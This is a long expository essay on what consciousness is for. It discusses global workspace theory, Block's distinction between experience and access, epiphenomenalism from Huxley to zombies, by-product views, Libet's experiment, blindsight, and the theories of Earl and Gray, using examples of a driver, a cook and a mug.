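# What consciousness is for: novel situations, danger and opportunity, and acting on objects

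## What does it mean to ask what consciousness is for?

Consciousness, in its most discussed sense, is experience, or what it is like to feel pain, see red or taste coffee. Biologists, psychologists and philosophers have long asked whether experience does anything useful for the creatures that have it. Proposed functions include coping with unfamiliar situations, signalling danger and opportunity, and supporting action on objects.

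A driver who has taken the same route to work for years, hardly noticing the turns, meets a barrier across the road and has to work out another way. A cook's hand jerks back from a hot pan, and then the cook feels a pain that lasts. Someone picks out one mug on a cluttered table and takes it by the handle. Each of these people does something sensible and is also conscious of something (the barrier, the pain, the mug), but this does not yet show that the consciousness helped.

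### The three claims

The claim about unfamiliar situations comes largely from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars put forward in 1988. On this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and a limited-capacity system, the workspace, makes selected information available to all of them at once. Information becomes conscious when it enters the workspace. According to the account in *Functions of Consciousness* (Seth, 2008), automatic processes handle familiar situations quickly and without consciousness, using ready-made responses. In new situations, the workspace lets separate processes work together on a response that none of them had stored. Baars therefore assigns consciousness to situations where no learned response fits, rather than to all complicated behaviour, which would include driving a known route. The stronger claim that unconscious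 processes can never produce such new responses would need separate evidence.

For danger, the most explicit recent statement is that of Newen and Montemayor (2025), in *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*. They call the simplest kind of consciousness "basic arousal", a sensitivity to pain, pleasure and other basic feelings that does not require focused attention. Its function, they argue, is to raise an alarm when breathing, temperature, water or some other condition that the body must regulate goes out of its tolerable range. An obvious difficulty is that the cook's hand starts to withdraw before the cook feels any pain. Newen and Montemayor accept this, and credit the felt pain with what happens afterwards:

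- It keeps the hand away from the heat, because the hand goes on hurting.
- It leads the person to spare the hand while it heals.
- It works as a general sign of bodily trouble, in new situations as well as known ones.
- It allows learning from a single event.

The last two items depend on unconscious learning being narrower and slower than conscious learning, which is something experiments can check.

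An animal may be hungry, thirsty and within reach of a predator all at once, so it has to weigh opportunity against danger. *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* (Fitch, Allen and Roskies, 2025) describes a proposal, which goes back to the physiologist Michel Cabanac, that the animal compares its drives by their valence, meaning how good or bad each one feels. Valence would serve as a common currency, putting unlike needs and risks on a single scale so that the animal can choose between them.

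The claim about objects needs more care, because picking up a mug involves two tasks. The person has to select the mug, which requires knowing what it is, where it stands and which way the handle points, and then steer the hand and open the fingers to the right width. Brogaard (2011) recounts that the neuroscientists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale first separated unconscious vision for action from conscious vision for perception, and later added a category of unconscious vision for perception. If they are right about action, a person can steer the hand without awareness. The remaining claim, about selection, is that a person has to be conscious of an object, including its place and shape, to begin acting on it unprompted. Its best-known illustration is Anthony Marcel's thirsty patient with blindsight, who would not reach for a glass of water in the blind part of the visual field. People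 with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex and respond with above-chance accuracy to things they deny seeing.

### Experience, access and being awake

All three claims use the word "conscious", which can easily change meaning in the middle of an argument, as the philosopher Ned Block (1995) showed in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*. He separates two concepts, phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is experience. Block thinks nobody can define it without going in a circle, and one can only point to examples. A state is access-conscious when its content is ready for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. Block treats speech as the least important of these because he wants to allow that a chimpanzee can have access-conscious states.

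Block describes a case in which a person may experience something before its content is available for reasoning and report. You are deep in conversation, and at noon you realise that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside the window for some time. On Block's reading, you experienced the noise all along, but its content became available only at noon. Others would say that you did not experience the noise until noon, and the example does not show which reading is correct.

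Block uses the distinction between experience and access to challenge an inference the philosopher John Searle drew from epileptic seizures. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield observed patients who had a seizure while walking, driving or playing the piano and who carried on mechanically, by his account with no consciousness at all. Searle reasoned that since consciousness and flexibility had disappeared together, consciousness must promote flexibility. But during such a seizure information also stops being available for planning and reasoning, and this loss of access could explain the rigid behaviour by itself. Block allows that the missing experience might cause the missing access, but he objects that people credit experience with an obvious function of access without further argument.

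The novelty claim is especially vulnerable to this complaint. A workspace's function is to make information widely available, so it is unsurprising that information entering it becomes more widely useful. This point concerns access to information, and it leaves open whether it matters that the driver also experiences the barrier.

Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025) argue in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness* that Block's two types are really two conditions, both of which a state must meet to be conscious: its content must be of a kind that can be experienced, and the system must access it. Phillips replies in *In defense of a distinction* that they give no grounds for ruling out experience without access, and that a new definition cannot show such experience to be impossible. Phillips seems right on this narrow point. But even under Mudrik and colleagues' proposal,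 one can ask what the phenomenal condition adds to access, so the question about function remains.

The question is also ambiguous about who or what is conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness* entry distinguishes a creature's being conscious, for instance by being awake and alert, from a particular mental state's being conscious, and notes that we also speak of creatures as conscious *of* things. The driver is awake both before and after the barrier comes into view, but what the driver is conscious of changes. Seth, following the philosopher David Rosenthal, warns that what an organism gains by being conscious tells us little about what it gains when a particular content is conscious. If a seizure removed consciousness altogether in Penfield's patients, it removed far more than awareness of one obstacle, so these cases cannot show what that awareness contributes.

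Rosenthal adds that mental content may have many of the same effects whether or not it is conscious. The information that a pan is hot makes the hand pull away in either case. The function of feeling the heat is only whatever the feeling adds to that, and it is very hard to remove the feeling from a living brain without changing anything else.

### Two senses of "function"

Even if experience has effects, they are not necessarily functions. The heart pumps blood and also makes a thudding noise, but only the pumping helps explain how oxygen gets round the body.

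Biologists and philosophers use "function" in two ways. A trait's selected function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Its causal-role function is what it now contributes to the abilities of the whole system, whatever its history. Pumping blood is a function of the heart in both senses, but Seth doesn't count the heart's thudding as a function in either.

Feathers show that a trait's present use can differ from what it was selected for. As Fitch and colleagues point out, fossils of feathered dinosaurs show that feathers came before powered flight, so flight cannot be why feathers first appeared. But the flight feathers of most living birds are asymmetric and curved in ways that suit flying, so their present use closely matches what they were selected for. Ostriches descend from birds that flew, but their wing feathers no longer serve flight, though they may help with temperature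 control or display. A biologist who studied only ostriches would therefore get the history of wing feathers wrong. Fitch and colleagues also observe that a bird has several kinds of feather with different uses. They expect the same of consciousness, so pain, vision and self-awareness may each need a separate answer.

Evidence for a selected function is hard to get. Seth cites the philosopher Robert Brandon's list of what an ideal case would include: evidence that selection took place, an ecological explanation of why the trait was an advantage, evidence that it is heritable, facts about population structure, and evidence about which form of the trait came first. Almost all of this is missing for consciousness, and it is hard to imagine how fossils could show it. Newen and Montemayor list three possibilities: consciousness may be an adaptation, an inseparable part of something else that is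 an adaptation, or a by-product that does nothing. Experiments on living people and animals mainly provide evidence about causal roles, which can support a claim about selection but can't establish it alone.

### Unnecessary, or without effect

People often confuse two sceptical positions about whether consciousness has a function. Conscious inessentialism, a term from the philosopher Owen Flanagan, is the view that any intelligent activity we carry out consciously could in principle be carried out without consciousness. Epiphenomenalism is the view that consciousness exists but has no effect on behaviour. Inessentialism could be true even if epiphenomenalism is false, because consciousness might affect behaviour that could also have been produced without it.

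Seth argues that neither view implies the other. Block's example of a computer that runs on water flowing through pipes illustrates why something unnecessary can still have an effect. An electrical computer could carry out the same computations without water, but draining the hydraulic computer would stop it. Similarly, if a robot found its way round a closed road without any experience, that would not show that a human driver's experience had no effect.

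Epiphenomenalism does not imply inessentialism either. Perhaps some behaviour requires a kind of brain activity that cannot occur without producing experience, but the brain activity alone causes the behaviour. Similarly, a petrol engine cannot run without making noise, but the noise does not turn the wheels. Inessentialism would then be false for that behaviour, because nothing could produce it without experience also being present, but epiphenomenalism could still be true.

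Defining a function in terms of consciousness doesn't refute inessentialism. If "introspection" means reporting one's conscious experiences, then introspection requires consciousness, but only because of how the word is defined. The same problem can arise with the three jobs, for example if a danger signal is defined as a felt pain. To be worth testing, each claim has to describe its job without mentioning experience (finding a new route, protecting an injured hand, picking up the right object). We can then ask whether experience contributes.

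### How researchers measure awareness

Dretske (2009) states in *What Good Is Consciousness?* that if consciousness is good for something, conscious things must differ from unconscious ones in some way that matters causally. The natural experiment is therefore to compare what people do when they are aware of a stimulus with what they do when they are not, which requires the experimenter to know when they are aware of it.

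The simplest way to test whether someone consciously saw something is to ask "Did you see it?" But people set their own standards for saying yes. A cautious person with a faint impression of a mug may answer no, while a bolder person with the same impression answers yes. Researchers who accept the cautious person's "no" will then describe faintly conscious perception as unconscious.

Graded ratings reduce this problem. The Perceptual Awareness Scale came from asking participants to build their own scale for stimuli near the limit of visibility. *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* lists the usual steps as no experience, a glimpse, a nearly clear experience and a clear one. Someone who reports a glimpse saw something but did not know what it was. That step matters for the claim about objects, because a person can know that something is on the table without knowing that it is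 a mug. An experimenter who counts glimpses as "unseen" loses this distinction. The scale still relies on each person's judgement of their own experience, and two people may rate the same experience differently.

In a forced-choice test, the person has to pick from fixed options, such as whether a briefly flashed line was vertical or horizontal, even if the choice feels like a guess. With two equally likely options, guessing gives 50% correct. Forcing a choice largely removes the problem of cautious answers, but the test measures whether the person can tell the options apart, which is not obviously the same as having an experience. If every score above chance counted as awareness, blindsight would be impossible by definition. And a person who scores at chance on the line's orientation may still have seen a flash.

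Researchers have no agreed best method for studying unconscious processing. *Studying unconscious processing* (Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025) reports an attempt by 32 researchers from rival camps to agree on one. They made ten recommendations, each supported by at least two thirds of the group, and listed nine issues on which they could not agree. For practical purposes, they count a stimulus as consciously perceived when the person has an experience of its relevant content and could report it if asked. They take no position on whether people also have experiences that they cannot report. This matters for the question of what consciousness is for, because an experiment in this tradition that finds people can do something "without awareness" has shown only that they can do it without reportable experience. As Seth notes, a person who denies seeing something may have had no experience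 of it, or may have had one they could not report. Phillips, in *Better methods won’t achieve consensus in consciousness science*, argues that researchers would go on disagreeing even if every laboratory adopted the recommendations, because the dispute is partly about what "unconscious" means.

Animals cannot tell researchers what they perceive, so researchers train them to respond in other ways. Fitch and colleagues describe monkeys that learned to hold down a button whenever they saw a face. The experimenters then showed a face to one eye and a house to the other. People shown such images say that they see the face and the house by turns. The monkeys held the button, let go and held it again, and brain activity changed in similar ways in both species. The images stayed the same, so the button presses tracked something about how the monkeys perceived them. But training can also link a response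 to information that an animal processes unconsciously. Cabral-Calderin, Hechavarria and Melloni (2025), in *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness*, warn that tests designed around human adults can wrongly indicate consciousness in infants and animals or fail to detect it.

With language models, the AI systems that produce text, they expect the error to be attributing too much consciousness, because these systems give fluent verbal reports but lack the biology and evolutionary history of animals. Someone who thinks that consciousness depends only on how a system processes information will not accept that reason. A less contentious reason is that a model trained on large amounts of human writing has learned how people describe their experiences, and it could produce such descriptions whether or not it had any experiences. Evidence that an AI system has access to its own internal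 states would not settle the matter either, since Mudrik and colleagues point out that it could have such access without being conscious.

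## Could consciousness have no effect on behaviour at all?

The best-known analogy for epiphenomenalism comes from the biologist Thomas Huxley (1874), who compared the consciousness of animals to a locomotive's steam whistle in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*. The engine produces the whistle's sound, but the sound does not help drive the engine. Similarly, Huxley thought, changes in an animal's brain produce both its movements and its feelings, but the feelings do not influence the movements.

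Huxley's evidence came mostly from frogs. If an experimenter cuts a frog's spinal cord and puts acid on its side below the cut, the frog wipes the acid off with the foot on that side. If the experimenter holds that leg, the frog eventually uses the other one. Huxley was confident that the frog felt nothing, because people with similar injuries have no feeling in their legs, although their feet still draw back from a tickle. A frog that has lost the front part of its brain can do much more. It swims when thrown into water, keeps its balance on a slowly turning hand and jumps round a book in its way. Huxley concluded that frogs do all this just as well without consciousness, and he saw no evidence that consciousness contributes when it is present.

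Huxley also described a French sergeant with a head wound who, every few weeks, spent 15 to 30 hours seemingly unable to sense pain, smells, sounds and most sights. Yet the man dressed, smoked, sang three songs as if on a stage and wrote a letter recommending himself for a medal. He also drank vinegar as readily as water. Huxley admitted that nobody could prove the sergeant was unconscious, but he extended his view to people in general, whom he called "conscious automata". On this view, the feeling of deciding to do something is only a sign of the brain state that causes the action.

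These cases are not enough to support Huxley's view that consciousness has no effect on behaviour. The frog without its forebrain does not manage as well as a normal frog. By Huxley's own account, it never moves unless disturbed, and it will starve rather than feed itself, although it swallows food put into its mouth. The operation removed a lot of brain tissue along with any consciousness, so we can't tell whether consciousness would have made a difference. And even if unconscious machinery can produce an action in a damaged animal, consciousness may still help to produce the same action in a healthy one.

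### James on pleasure and pain

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the psychologist William James answered Huxley with an argument from evolution. He pointed out that pleasures generally go with things that are good for an animal, and pains with things that are bad for it. Burns, hunger and suffocation feel unpleasant, while eating when hungry and resting when tired feel pleasant. If feelings affect behaviour, natural selection can explain this. James wrote that an animal that enjoyed suffocating would keep its head under water and die within four or five minutes. But if feelings have no effect, an animal could enjoy being burned and find breathing agonising, yet still do everything it needed to survive, so selection would not match its feelings to what is good or bad for it.

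Drunkenness is one exception, since many people enjoy it although it harms them. James replied that the exceptions are experiences that are either not vital or not universal. He quoted the physiologist Fick, who said that if every river ran with alcohol, people would by now either hate it or have nerves that could cope with it.

James also noticed that consciousness is most intense when we hesitate, such as before a dangerous leap, and fades when we act from habit. He thought a brain sensitive enough to respond to slight differences would also be unreliable, like dice that might fall any way, and that consciousness could "load" the dice in the animal's favour. This is an early version of the claim about unfamiliar situations. But the pattern is weak evidence that consciousness affects behaviour, because a hesitating brain might produce vivid experience as a side effect. James admitted he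 could not explain how a feeling would strengthen or weaken a nerve current.

The mathematician William Clifford, whom James quotes, held that when someone feels chilly and starts to run, only the nervous disturbance accompanying that feeling moves the legs. The same could be true of pain. Suppose a brain state makes an animal pull away from fire and avoid it afterwards, and also produces pain. If natural selection favours that brain state, pain will spread with it, even if the pain itself has no effect on behaviour.

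This explains why burns hurt, provided that the brain state that drives avoidance always produces pain. But why should it produce pain, rather than delight or no feeling at all? There are several possible answers:

- It may be a basic law of nature that such brain states feel unpleasant. An epiphenomenalist can say this without contradiction, but must accept that the law happens to suit the needs of animals remarkably well, for no further reason.
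- Pain may simply be the brain state, as lightning is an electrical discharge. There is then no coincidence to explain. But pain has all the effects that the brain state has, so epiphenomenalism is false.
- Perhaps a feeling counts as unpleasant only if it tends to make the creature avoid what causes it. A delightful burn that an animal always fled from would then be impossible. This also removes the coincidence, but an epiphenomenalist can hardly accept it, since it makes an effect on behaviour part of what unpleasantness is.

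James's argument therefore leaves epiphenomenalism with an unexplained coincidence, but doesn't refute it. Seth lists the fit between how states feel and what they do among the questions that would remain even if epiphenomenalism were true. The argument also applies to fewer experiences than James suggests, because it depends on feelings being good or bad. If the experiences of red and green were swapped and behaviour stayed the same, they would suit an animal's needs just as well, so the argument gives no reason to think colour experience does anything.

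### Zombies

In philosophy, a "zombie" is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a conscious person but has no experience. It pulls its hand off a hot pan, complains that it hurts and takes more care next time. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that because we can imagine such a creature, experience is conceptually distinct from anything brains and bodies do, and an account of what they do cannot explain experience.

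Fitch and colleagues argue that if experience has any unique function, zombies, which behave exactly like conscious creatures but feel nothing, are impossible. If an animal has to feel pain to learn to avoid the place where it got hurt, a creature that felt nothing would go back there, and so behave differently from a conscious one. They add that natural selection works only through outward consequences, so if experience evolved for some purpose, it must have affected behaviour.

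Fitch and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem to beg the question. By definition, a zombie does everything a conscious creature does, and in the more demanding version of the thought experiment it also has all the same physical processes. If learning to avoid a place depends on certain nerve cells changing their connections, those cells change in the zombie too. Someone who insists that the zombie couldn't learn without pain is rejecting this description and still has to show what is wrong with it. Fitch and colleagues respond by comparing consciousness with life. Life once seemed to need a divine spark, but biologists now explain it as a collection of material processes, and Fitch and colleagues are willing to bet that consciousness will be explained the same way. That seems a reasonable bet, but someone who finds zombies conceivable doesn't have to accept it.

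Whether the possibility of zombies supports epiphenomenalism depends on which kind of zombie we imagine. One that only behaves like us could have quite different machinery inside. If such a creature is possible, inessentialism is true, but Seth points out that epiphenomenalism may still be false. A zombie with a brain physically identical to ours would be stronger support for epiphenomenalism. If the same physical causes move its hand without any experience, it is hard to see what experience adds in our own case. Seth thinks such a creature is conceivable only to someone who already allows non-natural explanations of consciousness.

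No behavioural test could identify a zombie, because a zombie behaves just like a conscious person but has no experiences. In *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness*, the philosophers Owen Flanagan and Thomas Polger argue that examining the brain as well wouldn't make the test reliable. They think it is chauvinistic to insist that only a nervous system like ours can have experiences like ours, since artificial hearts and kidneys can do what natural ones do.

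If Fitch and colleagues are arguing against epiphenomenalism, they also ask for more than they need. Pain has an effect if it teaches people to avoid hot pans, even if something else could teach them the same thing.

### Could experience be a by-product?

Experience might have effects without having evolved because of them. Robinson, Maley and Piccinini (2015), in *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?*, suggest that consciousness is either a by-product of useful traits or an evolutionary accident. A spandrel is the curved space left between the arches that support a dome. Artists often decorated spandrels, but builders did not create them for that purpose. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin borrowed the word for traits that exist only because of other traits. One example is the eye's blind spot, a useless gap in vision where nerve fibres leave the eye through a hole in the retina.

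A by-product can still have effects. Reading, for example, may be a by-product of our large and complex brains, and it clearly affects what people do. Seth therefore distinguishes two kinds of epiphenomenalism. In the metaphysical kind, consciousness has no effects at all. In the biological kind, it may have effects, but they have never helped conscious organisms reproduce. The by-product view is compatible with either.

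Robinson and colleagues argue that natural selection can act on what goes on inside an animal only if it makes a difference outside. If two animals forage in the same way and use the same energy, selection cannot favour one because it has experiences. They then consider two replies. The strong reply is that some mental processes are impossible without consciousness. They doubt this, because people do so much unconsciously and machines now perform many tasks that need mental capacities in humans. The weak reply is that animals, as they evolved, need consciousness for certain processes, though differently built creatures might not. Robinson and colleagues concede that this would give consciousness a function. They object that it makes consciousness less special than we might have hoped, but that is no reason to think the weak reply is false.

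Nichols and Grantham (2000), in *Adaptive Complexity and Phenomenal Consciousness*, try to show that consciousness is an adaptation without saying what it is for. Several systems in the brain have to cooperate to combine sights, sounds and other sensations into a unified experience, and such complexity, as in the eye, usually indicates a history of selection. Robinson and colleagues reply that an unconscious system may do the combining, with the unified experience following as a by-product. The complexity is evidence that something in the system is an adaptation, but it doesn't tell us whether selection favoured experience itself.

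Mikhalevich (2025), in *Consciousness at sea*, accepts that if a trait is complex and takes a lot of resources to maintain, we have some reason to suspect that it is an adaptation, even before we know what it does. But she thinks we lack independent evidence that consciousness is complex or resource-intensive. She also denies that we should assume by default that consciousness is a by-product. Anyone who holds that view has to say which trait selection favoured instead, and how development ties consciousness to that trait.

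Her main example is valence, which is how good or bad a state is for the animal. Selection may have favoured states with valence because they guide the animal's choices. If experience and valence are parts of one trait, experience is adaptive too, but if they are separate traits, experience looks like a by-product of selection for valence. Whether experience is adaptive therefore depends partly on how biologists divide an animal into traits, and they have no settled method for doing this with minds.

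In principle, evidence could show whether experience is a by-product or an adaptation. Suppose, for example, that an animal combined its senses as well as others do, but without experience. If experience is a by-product of combining the senses, this animal should be no worse off, but if experience is an adaptation, it should do worse at some particular job. Evidence that experience uses more energy than the accompanying brain processes need would also favour adaptation, because selection tends to remove features that use energy without bringing any benefit. But researchers can't yet make these comparisons, because they have no test for experience that doesn't rely on the ability in question.

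### Libet's experiment

The neuroscientist Benjamin Libet seemed to find more direct evidence against conscious control. In a study published in 1985, he asked people to flex their right hand whenever they felt like it. They watched a spot revolve round a clock face and noted its position when they first became aware of the urge to move, while electrodes on their scalps recorded activity over the part of the brain involved in hand movements. Seth reports that a pattern called the readiness potential began about 350 milliseconds before people were aware of intending to move.

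Libet asked what role consciousness could have if the brain starts a voluntary act first. The conscious intention still came before the movement, so it could have been a later cause of it, just as a fuse sets off a firework after a match lights the fuse. Flanagan remarks that Libet's results are just what we should expect if conscious processes depend on unconscious ones. The results look alarming only to someone who thinks that a conscious decision must have no earlier cause.

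Libet himself suggested that people might consciously veto a movement that the brain had already begun to prepare. That would give consciousness a role, though the decision to veto may also begin unconsciously. Seth adds that the participants had to understand the instructions consciously, and without those instructions they probably wouldn't have flexed their hands.

The task is also unusual because the participants had no reason to move at one moment rather than another. Even if consciousness had no effect in that case, it might still help a driver work out a way round a closed road.

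### The thirsty patient and the hydraulic computer

Marcel's thirsty patient, who would not reach for a glass of water in the blind part of the visual field, appears to support the opposite conclusion. Block sets out the reasoning that people base on this case:

1. The patient is not conscious of the glass.
2. The patient's brain has some information about what is there, but the patient doesn't use it in reasoning, speech or deliberate action.
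3. Therefore, consciousness has the function of making such information available for these uses.

As far as we can tell from the patient's reports, the patient has no experience of the glass, but the patient also has no access to the information about it. As with Searle's argument from seizures, the lack of access is enough to explain the behaviour, because information cannot guide a decision if it never reaches the processes that make decisions.

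The conclusion may still be true. If the patient lacks access because the experience is missing, experience does have this function, but Block calls that a bold hypothesis. Alternatively, access may produce experience, or something else may produce both. Block also has a reservation about the example, because people with blindsight seem to perceive too little shape in the blind field to pick out a glass of water. The patient may just have had too little information, and experiments on blindsight have to check for this.

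Block illustrates the alternatives with a model by the psychologist Daniel Schacter, in which specialised processes send information to a system for phenomenal consciousness, which passes it on to an executive system that controls reasoning and deliberate action. Experience therefore affects behaviour, because information has to go through it to reach the executive system. If we reverse the order of the two systems, information reaches the executive system first, and the experience that follows has no effect on behaviour. We could also combine the two into a single system. All three arrangements can explain why the thirsty patient doesn't reach for the water, so the case doesn't favour any of them.

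Block notes that people sometimes suddenly think of the solution to a hard problem, which suggests that complicated reasoning can go on without being conscious in either sense. This counts against combining the two systems if combining them means that all such reasoning is conscious. He also discusses an experiment by the psychologist George Sperling, who showed people a grid of letters for around 50 milliseconds. They typically said that they had seen all or most of the letters, but could name only about half. When a tone immediately after the display indicated which row to report, they could usually name the letters in that row, whichever it was. Block thinks that they experienced all the letters without having access to all of them at once. A sceptic could reply that their brains briefly stored all the letters while they experienced most of them only vaguely. Even on Block's reading, the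 experiment shows at most that experience can occur without full access, and we would still need evidence that experience helps to produce access.

The reverse case would be a person who could freely use information from the blind field without experiencing anything there. Block calls this imaginary condition "superblindsight" and reports that none of the apparent examples he followed up turned out to be real. Experience and access seem closely connected, but this doesn't show which depends on the other.

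The psychologist Martha Farah made a related point against Schacter's model. She argued that if experience had its own system, brain damage should sometimes bypass it and leave a person with normal visual abilities but no experience. She said that nobody observes such patients and that blindsight is always worse than ordinary sight. Her claim about blindsight is too strong, since Block cites one patient who, in some conditions, could make out finer detail in parts of the blind field than in the sighted field. But his main reply is that Farah must be assuming that the system for experience does no information processing. The system might instead be like the water in his hydraulic computer, which nobody could bypass without stopping the machine, because the computer uses water to calculate. Our brains might use experience to make information available in the same way.

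The example shows only that something can be unnecessary and still have an effect. Inferring "without effect" from "unnecessary" is also tempting when a machine performs well. The example leaves open whether experience has an effect, like the water, or has none, like the gurgling in the pipes.

### "And then what happens?"

In *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, Dennett (2018) thinks that researchers have paid too little attention to what something causes, enables or changes once it becomes conscious. He called "And then what happens?" the hard question, in contrast to Chalmers's "hard problem" of explaining why there is experience at all.

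Dennett blames the neglect partly on how experiments work. Researchers can control a flash or a tone precisely, so they tend to start with the stimulus and follow its effects inwards. They then limit people to a simple response, such as pressing one of two buttons, because free responses would be too varied to analyse. This gives clean data but hides most of what people can do with a conscious thought. Dennett's own answer to his question is that almost anything can happen. If someone asks you to imagine climbing a rope with a wastebasket over your head, you can do it at once, and then laugh, describe the scene or wonder whether you would fall. He doubts that a chimpanzee familiar with ropes and baskets could combine them in imagination so freely.

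Someone who accepts Block's distinction will find the question incomplete, because becoming conscious of something usually brings both experience and access. Dennett doesn't see this as a problem, because he denies that experience has private, intrinsic qualities left to explain once we have described everything a conscious content does. Anyone who disagrees needs a harder comparison, between cases where the same information is available with and without the experience. For the cook, we would have to ask whether someone whose brain registered the burn just as fully, but who felt no pain, would still protect the hand while it healed.

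## How could consciousness help when no learned response fits?

People learning to drive have to think about the clutch and can hardly hold a conversation at the same time. A year or two later they change gear without noticing. With practice, an action needs less and less attention, which psychologists call automatisation. The attention comes back if something goes wrong, so drivers will break off almost any conversation if the gear lever sticks.

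*The biological function of consciousness* (Earl, 2014) describes automatic actions as fast because each has its own trigger and depends on nothing else. If a child runs into the road, the driver brakes at once, whatever is happening in the car.

But ignoring everything else can also lead people astray. Suppose a driver needs to buy milk on the way home from work. The shop is down a side road that the driver has never taken from this direction, so the driver has to turn left at a junction where the usual route goes straight on. The junction looks the same as it does every evening, and it triggers the usual response. If the driver is thinking about work, they will probably drive home without the milk. Earl cites the psychologists James Reason and Donald Norman on such slips, which happen when someone sets out to do something unusual, starts thinking about something else, and reaches a point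 where the unusual course overlaps with a habitual one.

Someone lost in a strange town only has to find a new response, but the driver also has to hold back an old one. People are usually very conscious of what they are doing in both situations, but as with James's observation about hesitation, this doesn't show that being conscious helps.

### Penfield's patients

Seizures may not offer better evidence, even though they appear to take away consciousness while the person carries on. Searle credited consciousness with flexibility on this basis, but Block objected that Penfield's patients had also lost access to information. Another difficulty is that one patient who had seizures while driving sometimes found out afterwards that he had gone through red lights.

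Stopping at a red light is one of a driver's most practised habits, so I would expect it to survive if only consciousness were missing. The man may have failed to stop because the seizure disrupted some of his habits too, or perhaps because stopping at lights takes more consciousness than drivers suppose. Either way, his case doesn't show how ordinary habits work without consciousness. The patients may also have been conscious for some of the time, since someone who remembers nothing of a journey may have experienced it and then forgotten it.

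Searle may still be right about flexibility. His inference would be more convincing if we knew what consciousness could do for the driver at the junction that a habit couldn't, and theorists have given several answers.

### Broadcasting to the rest of the brain

On Baars's global workspace theory, the driver already has the information needed for the new response, but it is scattered among processes that don't normally work together. The workspace could bring it together as follows:

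1. Several specialised processes run at once. One keeps the car in its lane, another recognises landmarks, and another stores what the driver knows about the town.
2. These processes compete for the workspace, which has room for very little at a time. The driver notices an empty coffee cup, and the thought of milk gets in.
3. The workspace makes this thought available to all the processes. The one that stores knowledge of the town responds with the location of the shop, which enters the workspace in turn.
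4. The process that recognises landmarks can now treat the junction as the place to turn left, and the driver's practised routines carry out the turn.

None of these processes had "turn left here" stored in advance.

In 2001, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache developed a biological version of the theory, in which neurons with long-distance connections link otherwise separate processes and keep the selected information active. They argued that people need this system to hold on to information after a stimulus has gone, to combine mental operations in new ways, and to start intentional actions. They did not claim that people are conscious of the operations themselves. In an example that Earl quotes, we can notice that a sentence is ungrammatical with no idea how our brains worked that out.

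The workspace's small capacity is useful because the processes would have no common problem to work on if it broadcast everything at once. But it also means that a passenger's question can push the thought of the milk out of the workspace just before the junction, and the driver then follows habit.

A process that receives the thought of milk must also be able to use it, so broadcasting alone doesn't solve the driver's problem. Marchetti (2022) notes in *The why of the phenomenal aspect of consciousness* that various theorists say consciousness puts information into a format that language, memory and decision-making can all use. That would help, but much of the explanation then depends on the format, so the theorists need to say what it is.

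### Consciousness as input

Earl denies that the driver's conscious thoughts do the deciding. In one of his examples, a noise interrupts his reading, and he wonders whether to carry on or have a coffee first. He feels pulled both ways, and then he gets up and makes the coffee. He knows that he has chosen, but he didn't experience anything that did the choosing. Earl also cites a study in which interviewers used a technique to help people recall their decisions in detail. People could describe what they felt beforehand, and the relief or determination by which they knew they had decided, but they did not describe the step in between.

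This is good evidence that we don't observe our own decision-making. It's weaker evidence that experience plays no part in our decisions, because something can cause a decision without our seeing how.

Earl still argues that consciousness must be useful, because it is so complex and usually represents the world fairly accurately. He also thinks that it consists entirely of information. Information can't do anything unless some process uses it, so he concludes that consciousness must be the input to a process that determines behaviour. He calls this unconscious process the flexible response mechanism, and thinks it works out what to do when automatic responses would do badly.

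In the driver's case, the input includes the sight of the junction, the location of the shop and the intention to buy milk. The flexible response mechanism uses these to produce a decision to turn left. The driver becomes conscious of the decision, which then serves as input to the next step. A separate unconscious system, with its own more precise information about the position of the driver's limbs, turns the wheel. If the driver goes to the shop every week, the whole sequence may eventually become automatic.

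Earl supports his theory by matching what we experience to what such a mechanism would need. It would need a limited selection of information, because irrelevant details would slow it down or send it off on another task. It would sometimes need information for longer than the fraction of a second it takes to steer a hand, and it would have to consider things that aren't currently happening. Conscious experience fits each of these requirements, and Earl says the only possible explanation is that consciousness is the mechanism's input. But experience would fit them equally well if it only displayed what the mechanism was working on, as a screen can show a calculation without contributing to it. Earl rules this out by assuming that consciousness can't be separated from the brain structure that produces it, which an epiphenomenalist wouldn't accept.

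He has some experimental evidence too. Navindra Persaud and Alan Cowey asked GW, a patient with blindsight, to say "up" when a stimulus appeared in the lower part of his visual field and "down" when it appeared in the upper part. GW did this correctly on his sighted side, but on his blind side he gave the stimulus's real position more often than chance. His brain had registered where the stimulus was, but he couldn't use that information to override the obvious answer, which is similar to what the driver at the junction has to do. As with the thirsty patient, though, GW lacked access to the information as well as the experience, so we can't tell which of the two he needed.

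### Noticing the missed turn

The psychologist Jeffrey Gray observed that conscious perception is slow. According to Closer to Truth's *Gray’s Brain-Built World-Model*, light reaching the eye takes about a quarter of a second to produce a conscious visual experience. Times Higher Education's *Last great mystery is in the grey cells* gives Gray's example of a tennis player, who finishes her return shot well before she could become aware of the serve. Gray concluded that experience can't control such fast actions, and suggested that it helps detect errors afterwards.

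Gray's theory depends on a comparator, a system that compares what the brain predicted with what happened. He located it in and around the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. The philosopher Liam Dempsey explains in his 2005 review of Gray's book that the only comparator outputs to enter consciousness are those that are unexpected or give important feedback about what the person is doing. Consciousness then allows "a second look" at whatever has just gone wrong, and unconscious systems use the result to do better next time.

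On an ordinary evening, every landmark appears as predicted, so the driver is hardly conscious of the journey. On the evening of the shopping trip, the driver can go straight past the turning without any mismatch if the predictions come only from habit, because the usual road appears as expected. But if the plan to buy milk also produces a prediction, such as a shop sign on the left, the comparator can detect that no sign has appeared. The driver then suddenly realises that the turning was some way back.

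Gray's theory explains this jolt better than the other theories, but it's less helpful in explaining how the driver planned the trip or now finds the way back. A quarter of a second is too slow for returning a tennis serve, but a driver can usually see a junction coming for several seconds, so Gray's argument about timing doesn't rule out experience guiding the turn itself.

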